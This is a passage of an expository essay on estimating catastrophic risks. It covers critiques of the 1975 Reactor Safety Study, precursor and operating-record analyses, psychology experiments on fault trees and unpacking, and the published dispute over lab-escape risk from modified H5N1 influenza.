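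The group was sure about the error bounds but unsure about the estimate, because it had found mistakes in both directions and had no way to weigh them. The study had often used regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions and gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, so its probabilities might be too high. But it had also dealt poorly with failures that had a shared cause and might have missed some paths to an accident, so they might be too low. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with the suggestion that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

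The estimate for the control rods shows how little evidence a probability in the study could rest on. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they are inside the core, and the analysts needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. Data gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a single rod. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, it is one in a million. The analysts treated these two figures as lower and upper bounds and used the square root of their product, one in a billion, as their estimate.

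An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher, and no data favoured either kind of average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They thought it better to report only bounds in such cases, provided the bounds were close enough together to be useful. (Some bounds hold however strongly the failures depend on one another.)

They preferred an analysis that the NRC's own staff had made from the operating record. During a test in Germany, the entire shutdown system of an American-designed reactor had turned out not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the probability that the system would be out of order when needed was

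1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

or four to five times the study's estimate. A single failure is thin evidence, but it came from a real shutdown system, with whatever shared causes real systems have.

In March 1975, seven months before the final version of the study came out, a single fire started by human error at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart, which were meant to prevent a fire in one tray from disabling both a system and its backup. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves, and the reactor's only remaining source of water was a small pump meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time.

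In an appendix, Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire had one chance in 300 of leading to a core melt. The calculation included the chance that the last four valves could have failed sooner. They had failed after five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied them with compressed air ran out. The team knew only the time of failure, so it assumed that the valves could fail at random at any moment, with five and a half hours as the average, which gave a 63% chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues compared this to watching a car run out of petrol after 250 miles and concluding that it had a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank. They declined to say whether one in 300 was too high or too low.

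The group could not agree on how complete the study was. Some members thought that paths missing from the study would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something worse would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complicated as a reactor well enough to be confident that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

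Error bounds that are too narrow can also make the risk itself look smaller. The study's headline figures were medians, with the true value as likely to be above as below. It described its uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so a figure was as likely to be five times too low as five times too high, but an underestimate of that size raises the average far more than an overestimate lowers it. If the factor of 5 covers the middle 90% of the curve, the average core-melt rate is about 1 in 12,400. With the same median and a factor of 30, it is about 1 in 2,400. The expected number of accidents depends on the average, so accepting the median and calling it uncertain isn't enough to estimate that number.

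The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues had called a poor description of the study. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC also said that it no longer considered the numerical estimate of overall risk reliable.

The industry's consultants disagreed with the group about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the group's main point.

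### Near-accidents as evidence

Lewis and colleagues had also urged the NRC to analyse *precursors*, events that could have been the first steps of a serious accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. The analyst sets the probability that this pump works to zero and recalculates the risk.

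In the invented reactor, a broken pump leaves the plant dependent on the other pump and the valve. The chance of a pipe break during those six months is about half of 1/1,000, and multiplying it by 0.0101 gives a one in 200,000 chance of a core melt. That chance would have been one in 10 million with both pumps working and one in 2,000 with both broken. The three cases are very different evidence about the plant, even though no accident happened in any of them.

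Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, used plant operators' reports to estimate how often severe core damage would occur across the American nuclear industry. They screened about 19,400 reports of events between 1969 and 1979, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. For each precursor, they estimated the probability that severe core damage would have followed, given what had already gone wrong, and they used these probabilities to estimate a rate per reactor-year.

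One of the 169, the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, had ended in severe core damage. The reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The Browns Ferry fire was another major contributor.

The estimated frequency of severe core damage was between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure for core melts. A core can suffer severe damage without melting completely, but this difference in definition is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

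There are better reasons to doubt the higher figure. Three Mile Island accounts for about half of it, and a record that ends in the year of an accident makes such accidents look frequent. In a preface, the director of the centre that ran the project asked whether the frequency of such an accident in early 1979 had been once in four years or once in 100. He thought the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 or even 100 times too high. The range from 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 should therefore not be read as an error range. He also thought it quite likely that, given the statistical uncertainty, the new estimate did not differ significantly from the old one.

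Minarick and Kukielka also found that many of their rates for individual failures were within a factor of 10 of those in the 1975 study. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if the rates for two failures on a path are each wrong by a factor of 10 in the same direction, the estimated probability of the whole path is wrong by a factor of 100.

NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* records that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the power companies had set up after Three Mile Island, issued its own review in September 1982, three months after the study appeared. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues followed in February 1983 with *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"*. They worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka, so the review was not fully independent.

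*WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, had already argued from the growing operating record that the 1975 estimate of core-melt probability could not be too low, and that its error bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily by much. After the peer review of the precursor study, its managers planned to use more data from individual plants, according to NRC minutes. The next edition, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 1980 and 1981 and estimated a lower frequency, though not all the decreases behind that estimate were statistically significant.

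### The operating record

We can now compare the 1975 estimate with far more operating experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the roughly 400 in operation add about 400 more each year. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about one core melt so far.

A large part of a reactor core has melted in three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. This count leaves out partial melting in a few early gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down after an earthquake and a tsunami.

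| Fukushima counted as | Core melts | Observed rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Three accidents | 5 | about 1 in 4,000 | 5 |

Three reactors melted, so they count as three events in an estimate of how often a given reactor melts, but as one in an estimate of how often the world will face such a disaster.

The choice also affects whether the record seems to refute the estimate. If one core melt is expected, three or more will happen by chance about 8% of the time, which is not remarkable. Five or more will happen only about 0.4% of the time, which looks like a refutation. But the 0.4% figure holds only if the five melts were independent, and a single tsunami knocked out the power that cooled all three reactors at Fukushima, a shared failure like the flooded basement. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among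 the shared causes and doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

Even with the right count, the worldwide rate is an imperfect test of the study's estimate. Rasmussen's team examined two American reactors in detail, one of each main type, and extended the results to about 100 plants. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with a graphite core, which the team had not analysed. The Fukushima reactors were more similar to those in the study, since they were boiling-water reactors of American design, but they stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. Plants also changed after 1975, partly because of the study and partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000, which Rasmussen's team expected to be safer.

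The American record is a closer match but much shorter, with roughly 5,000 reactor-years and one accident, at Three Mile Island. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 22%, so the accident is hardly evidence against the estimate. It may not count as a core melt in the study's sense, because the molten fuel stayed inside the steel reactor vessel, while the study predicted that a melted core would eat through the concrete floor.

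The accident record is evidence against the most optimistic replies. If core melts were 12 times rarer than the 1975 figure, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be around one in 11,000. Differences in reactor design could explain part of this mismatch, but probably not all of it. The safest conclusion is that 1 in 20,000 was somewhat too low for the world's reactors as a group, and that nobody can say with confidence whether it was too low for the two reactors the team studied.

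### What the trees revealed

The study was more useful for comparing accident paths than for estimating their total probability. If every probability in a tree is five times too low, the total is wrong, but the ranking of the paths may still be right, and engineers can use the ranking to decide what to fix. In one of the two reactor types, the largest contributor to the core-melt probability was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way. The affected plants had dealt with it by the time Lewis and colleagues reported.

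Even where data were too poor for a reliable probability, the group recommended drawing the trees. It advised analysts to state the limits of what they know and, at most, put bounds on the rest. The NRC eventually adopted the method and now says it plays a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

The study also changed the view of which accidents mattered, concluding that much of the risk came from *transients* (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down), small leaks of cooling water and human error. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these enough priority. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a transient, followed by a small leak through a stuck valve. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

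## Experiments on how listing causes changes probability judgements

Rasmussen's team thought it had found nearly all the important ways a reactor core could melt. In the late 1970s, psychologists in Oregon tested whether people can tell when a list of causes has large gaps, using a more familiar failure, a car that won't start.

### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Six main branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and mischief, and a seventh covered "all other problems". They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many were due to each branch.

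Of these students, 93 saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Both pruned trees kept the "all other problems" branch, where the missing causes belonged. The average answers come from a later account by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) in *Facts vs. Fears*.

| Delays out of 100 | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
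|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition | 14 | – | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| "All other" if it had absorbed the missing branches | – | 47 | 61 |

If the students with the first pruned tree had not thought of the missing causes at all, and had divided the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the same proportions as the first group, they would have assigned 13 delays to "All other problems". They assigned 14. For the second pruned tree, the same calculation gives 17, but the students assigned 23, so a few of them may have thought of missing causes, such as battery problems.

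A second study replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

The psychologists then tried professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree put 22 delays under "all other problems", when they should have put 44, judging by the answers of 13 colleagues who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share into "all other", against 16% for the students, though with so few mechanics the difference may be due to chance.

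The students may simply have trusted the diagram. The instructions described the branches as "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably have inferred that anything missing was minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others: that missing causes do not come to mind, and that the categories are ambiguous. The distinction matters because a warning might help people who trust the diagram too much but would do little for people who can't think of the missing causes. The original instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything, but the students' estimates for "all other" were still far too small.

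### A story that seems likelier than its ending

The fault-tree experiments concern causes that people leave out. Adding a cause can produce the opposite error, making a path seem more probable because its description is more detailed.

By the laws of probability, two events cannot both happen more often than either one happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with Linda, a fictitious woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the fallacy.

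Their experiment on forecasters bears more directly on risk maps. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul took part, most of them professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios at work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was over three times the first, even though the suspension would happen in every case where both events did.

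Students also judged a specific disaster more likely than the general one that included it. They put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance that a Californian earthquake would cause such a flood at 3.1%. In both experiments different people judged the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The comparison also doesn't show which figure was wrong. Forecasters who read the invasion story may have overrated its probability, or those who read nothing about Poland may have failed to think of a reason why relations might break down, which is the same mistake as forgetting a branch of the tree.

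Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a plausible cause draws attention to how readily it would produce the effect. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a break in relations. That is a thought about the probability of a break *given* an invasion, and it pulls up the estimate for the two together. With some invented numbers, suppose that an invasion has a probability of 1%, that a break would follow it 30% of the time, and that a break without an invasion has a probability of 0.1%. Then

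- invasion and break: 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%
- break by any route: 0.3% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%

The answer to either question is less than 0.5%, although the 30% is easy to imagine and argue about.

An experiment on judgements about heart attacks supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% said that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman then asked a new group of 90 about two unrelated men, one having had a heart attack and the other being over 55. The error rate fell to 29%, because one man's age did not help to explain the other's heart attack.

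Someone who multiplies conditional probabilities along a path can't commit the fallacy on that path, since each new link can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. But a persuasive story can still raise the value that somebody puts on any link. A map of the solvent leak could therefore give too high a figure for the tank and too low a figure for illness in the town, because nobody had drawn the lorry on the bridge. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. (A similar dispute arises over multi-step arguments about AI.)

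### Splitting an event into named causes

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, brought these results under one account. In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

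s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The important assumption is that a general description usually has less support than its named parts added together. Naming the parts is called *unpacking*.

In the factory example, suppose that people in the town have fallen ill from the solvent. If "the tank" and "some other source" each have a support of 1, the tank's probability is 50%. If somebody then replaces "some other source" with "a lorry, a pipeline or some other source", with supports of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the alternatives add up to 1.6. The tank's probability falls to 1/2.6, or 38%, with no new evidence about the tank. Unpacking the tank into causes such as a corroded seam or a failed valve would raise its probability again.

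Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995). Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Adding the three diagnoses lowered the probability given to gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

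The second experiment involved a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv judged the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Four groups each estimated the probability of a different outcome. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have summed to 100%, but they summed to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). All four groups' estimates were also higher than published frequencies. A committee that assigned each outcome to a different specialist would make the same mistake without any of its members noticing.

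To test whether people simply inflate any probability a researcher asks about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. They asked half for the probability that the man would survive his stay in hospital and half for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%, so the excess came from the unnamed alternatives. "Dies in hospital" has one obvious alternative, while "lives for one to ten years" has several, and a doctor who concentrates on that range gives the others too little weight. Tversky and Koehler had also made the choice of question plainly arbitrary by asking people what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the respondent's own telephone number. The percentages for the different digits still summed to more than 100.

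Unpacking can also change people's decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. Both versions of the description said that other diagnoses were possible. Of the students, 20% recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis, and 32% did when it also named four more serious conditions.

The direction of the effect varies. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that judged probabilities summed to more than one in some experiments and less than one in others. They also cite earlier work in which the probabilities of two complementary outcomes summed to less than one. These results count against support theory in its original form, and they mean that an analyst can't correct for unpacking with a standard discount.

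### When breaking a question into parts helps

None of this shows that analysts should give up on parts and guess the whole. Tversky and Kahneman found that extra questions could prevent many of the errors they had produced. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second question the higher figure, which is impossible. Three changes to the questions reduced the errors:

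- When the students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, 31% made the error.
- When the questions were about how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did.
- With both changes together, in a group of 360 students, 11% did.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Koehler's results lend this argument some support, since unpacking affected frequency judgements less than probability judgements.

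But asking for counts isn't enough on its own, and it seems to help most when a person can compare the part with the whole. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel. A second group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter, which includes all the "ing" words. The median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words and only 4.7 for the larger class. In the health survey, by contrast, each student answered both questions, and thinking about 100 particular men made it easy to see that one group was part of the other.

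The wording of a question also affects probability judgements. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people judged how deadly various illnesses were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who had a heart attack would die, and their average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many people survived a heart attack for each one who died, and their answers converted to 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. Both groups were estimating the same conditional probability, the sort of number that goes on a link, but their answers differed by a factor of about 100.

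Consistent estimates can still be wrong. Someone who says that 5% of the men have had heart attacks, and that 4% have had one and are over 55, is consistent whatever the true figures are. Testing whether listing parts improves accuracy requires questions with known answers, such as those in Slovic and colleagues' data on causes of death. Lay people's average estimates of annual US deaths from lung, breast and stomach cancer and leukaemia add up to about 18,500, but the recorded total was about 217,000. For all cancers together they estimated about 45,600, compared with a recorded 328,000. Their estimates were therefore too low by a factor of about 12 for the four listed cancers and about 7 for all cancers. The difference between these factors may not mean much, because averages of many people's answers needn't add up. Still, naming the kinds of cancer evidently didn't give people knowledge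 they lacked.

Breaking a question into parts should help most when somebody knows more about the parts than about the whole, as the reactor analysts did with pumps and valves. If every part is as poorly understood as the whole, splitting the question only produces more guesses, and the way it is split can influence them. Fischhoff and colleagues found that students judged one branch of the car fault tree to be more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

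### Precautions for a mapmaker

Adding a branch for "all other causes", like Kaplan and Garrick's extra row, may not be enough. Both pruned trees in the car experiment had such a branch, and students gave it less than half the probability it was due. To judge how large the branch should be, an analyst could ask people who have not seen the map to list causes, then count how many are missing from it. If they keep naming new causes, the branch should get a larger share of the probability. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which would rule out comparing a path of five carefully described links with a single line marked "other".

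Putting a wide range on the residual may not be enough either, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits they are 98% sure contain the true value, the value falls outside those limits 20% to 50% of the time. They also report that the Reactor Safety Study used the same procedure to set its bounds. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the ranges contained it.

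It takes little effort to check estimates for consistency. The same person should estimate the probability of the final harm both by any route and by the mapped path alone, and the estimate for the mapped path must not be higher. If outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities should sum to one. When they don't, dividing each by the total corrects the sum. This would lower the heart patient's estimated chance of dying in hospital from 14% to about 9%. But it assumes that the doctors exaggerated every outcome in the same proportion, and nothing in the experiment supports that.

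Checking that the answers add up to 100 also can't reveal a missing cause. The students with pruned trees gave answers that added up to 100, as required, even though the battery or the ignition was missing from their trees. The experimenters discovered the problem only by giving different trees to different people. A mapmaker can do the same by drawing two maps of one hazard, splitting the experts at random between them and comparing the totals. If the totals are far apart, the experts' numbers depend heavily on how the map is drawn.

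## Laboratory-modified influenza: one hazard, estimates many orders of magnitude apart

In the early 2010s, virologists made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which they use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to learn which wild bird viruses might start a pandemic. Critics feared that one of the modified strains could escape in a laboratory accident and cause a pandemic.

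Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the chance of a pandemic from laboratory-modified influenza at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory works with it. Six weeks later, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam whose group had made one of the modified strains, estimated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an escape from his facility would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. Both estimates cover accidents by trained staff, not deliberate misuse or what novices might do with AI help.

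### An estimate from other laboratories' accidents

Lipsitch and Inglesby's map has two links, an infected laboratory worker and the spread of that infection around the world, and they combined them by the chain rule. For the first they used American reports on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as especially dangerous. Between 2004 and 2010 there were four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second link they cited a simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which gave a 10% to 20% chance that an infection would escape control, and simpler models that gave anything from 5% to 60%. The two ends of the range are then

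- 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%
- 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

or a pandemic about once in 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

The estimate for the first link came from incident records at other laboratories working on other pathogens. The 2,044 laboratory-years also include work at levels 2 and 4, because nobody had published separate totals, so the true rate at level 3 must have been higher than 0.2%.

A second set of records shows how uncertain even this link is. Level 3 laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 full-time years. Dividing the four select-agent infections by the 70,000 person-years of people with access gives one for every 17,500 person-years. The first rate is about 165 times the second, partly because many people with access spend little time in the laboratory or work at another level.

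There is even less evidence on the second link. Merler and colleagues note that none of the 11 infections reported at all levels in those seven years spread to anyone else. By the usual 95% standard, that result is compatible with a chance of spread as high as 24% per infection. None of the 11 involved a virus, so they also provide little evidence about influenza.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, assuming that it infected 24% to 38% of seven billion people and killed 1% to 60% of those infected. The lower figure looks like an error, since multiplying their lowest inputs gives 17 million, which also fits their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too low, as well as reasons it might be too high, including better containment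 in the laboratories that do this work.

### Fouchier's calculation, link by link

Fouchier objected that historical averages don't reflect the precautions at his facility, which include airtight cabinets, experienced staff who handle animals in pairs, vaccination and quarantine. He took the rate from the same records and multiplied it by a fraction for each precaution. The last column of the table shows how much each step contributes to the gap between the two estimates.

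| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Basis of Fouchier's value | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | 0.2% per laboratory-year | under 0.014% a year for 10 people | Other laboratories' incident records | 14 times |
| Containment and training | no adjustment | × 0.1 | Assumed | 10 times |
| Vaccine prevents infection | no adjustment | × 0.35 | Studies of the general population | 3 times |
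| Antiviral drug prevents infection | no adjustment | × 0.2 | Studies of the drug | 5 times |
| Infection goes undetected | included in the spread figure | no value | Assumed not to matter | – |
| Infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | Lipsitch and Inglesby's range | none |
| Vaccinated, treated worker sheds less virus | no adjustment | × 0.01 | Assumed, with supporting studies | 100 times |
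| Quarantine | no adjustment | × 0.01 | Assumed from number of contacts | 100 times |
| Virus suits ferrets, not people | no adjustment | × 0.5 | Assumed | 2 times |

Multiplying the figures in Fouchier's column gives between 2.5 and 30 chances in a trillion per year for the whole facility, or between once in 400 billion years and once in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is about 40 million times higher at either end of the range.

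(Fouchier calls his endpoint "onward transmission", which could mean one further case and not a pandemic. But his starting range of 5% to 60% is Lipsitch and Inglesby's chance of global spread, so the two results are close enough to compare.)

The factor of 14 in the first row comes from two differences. Fouchier counted only viral infections and, since there were none, used "fewer than one", whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby had counted four infections. His laboratory also had 10 people with access, while the average select-agent laboratory had 34.

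We can see which link matters most by putting Lipsitch and Inglesby's values into Fouchier's calculation one at a time, using the upper end of each range. Their infection rate of 0.2% reduces his 33 billion years to about 17 million. Their 60% for spread, substituted alone, reduces the 33 billion to about 1.7 million. The spread link therefore accounts for more of the gap, a factor of 20,000 compared with 2,000 for infection. Nearly all of the 20,000 comes from two round numbers, a hundredfold reduction for shedding and another for quarantine.

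Fouchier justified the quarantine figure by saying that an adult ordinarily has about 100 contacts in five days, and that a quarantined worker would have at most one, a partner at home. But a partner shares meals and a bedroom with the infected worker, while most of the other 99 contacts are brief. Quarantine should therefore reduce the chance of transmission by much less than a factor of 100.

### Were the precautions independent?

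Fouchier multiplied the effects of the precautions together as if they were independent, but a shared cause could disable several of them at once, as the flood in the pump basement did.

One such cause is an unnoticed exposure, because drugs and quarantine begin only after someone notices. Neither calculation treats this as a separate step. Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60% includes it, since Merler and colleagues' simulation included undetected infections. Fouchier thought an unnoticed exposure unlikely because his staff monitor the equipment electronically and by eye, but he did not estimate its probability. However, a 2008 review by Kimman and colleagues found that most laboratory infections had no identifiable direct cause.

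Suppose, for illustration, that the staff miss one exposure in ten. If vaccination alone still cuts shedding a hundredfold, and Fouchier's other figures hold, the estimated probability rises by a factor of about 50, from once in 33 billion years to once in about 650 million. If vaccination doesn't reduce shedding at all, it rises by a factor of about 5,000, to once in about 7 million years.

An infection could also happen outside the laboratory that holds the virus. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of level 3 laboratories, either believing it was harmless or not knowing that a deadly flu virus had contaminated it. People in the receiving laboratory would have had none of the source laboratory's protections. If such a mistake infected someone with a ferret-adapted strain, the chance of spread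 would be up to 30% by Fouchier's own figures. For his total to be right, such mistakes would have to cause an infection less than once in 10 billion years.

The precautions also depend on one another, because a worker who falls ill despite the vaccine and the drug is more likely than others to be someone in whom they worked badly. Fouchier concedes that the vaccine and drug may have been insufficient in such a case, but he still credits them with a hundredfold reduction in the virus the worker sheds.

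### The published exchange

The journal *mBio* published Lipsitch and Inglesby's (2015) *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* on the same day as Fouchier's letter. The reply first addressed how he had used the absence of viral infections. When there have been no events in *n* years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, not 1/*n*. Using all 2,044 laboratory-years as *n* gives a limit of 0.15% a year, only slightly below Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate of 0.2%. The proper *n* would be the number of years in level 3 laboratories that work on viruses, which is smaller and gives a higher limit. The absence of viral infections in these records therefore can't show that virus laboratories are safer.

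They also accused Fouchier of counting the vaccine and the drugs twice. Many of the workers in the historical records had been vaccinated or treated promptly, so the 0.2% is largely a rate for people who already had that protection. They thought that drugs and a well-matched vaccine would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times as he had assumed. That correction alone would reduce his figure from 33 billion years to about 2 billion, so many of his other assumptions would also have to be wrong for the estimates to come close to each other.

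The two sides disagreed most sharply over whether the ferret results applied to people. Fouchier argued that his strains had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the research was done because ferrets help to predict what a virus will do in people, and that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans, they argued, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who used the results to pick out dangerous wild viruses would be wrong three times out of four. This is a good argument against claiming both low risk and high predictive value, but it doesn't settle how well ferret results predict what happens in people.

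They ended with a warning from Ord and colleagues that when a calculation gives an event an extremely low probability, a mistake in the calculation may be more likely than the event. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's model is badly wrong and that the true figure is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest, 0.01% a year. That possibility alone adds a probability of one in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his total.

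Fouchier conceded some of this in April 2015, while answering another critic, Lynn Klotz. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points as valid:

- The factor of 10 for containment and training was an explicit assumption that needed further analysis.
- Vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu types under study.
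- Safety measures could not prevent someone from deliberately removing a virus.

He did not withdraw his estimate, and he pointed out that none of the CDC incidents had infected anyone. He also rejected Klotz's assumption that 30 laboratories would do this work for 10 years, saying that only slightly more than a handful had ever done it.

Fouchier's best general argument is that natural flu pandemics, which have occurred about every 30 years, are far likelier than an escape. How much likelier depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports Klotz's count of 14 laboratories doing such work by 2017. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, together they would cause one every 70 to 700 years. So even on the figures of Fouchier's critics, natural pandemics are the greater danger, although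 an extra pandemic every few centuries would be a very serious harm for one line of research to cause.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate deserves more weight than Fouchier's. It is probably too high for a facility as careful as his, and they accepted that an assessment should take some account of its precautions. But his estimate depends on several precautions never failing together, and no record of laboratory work is nearly long enough to support that.

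### What the Gryphon assessment could quantify

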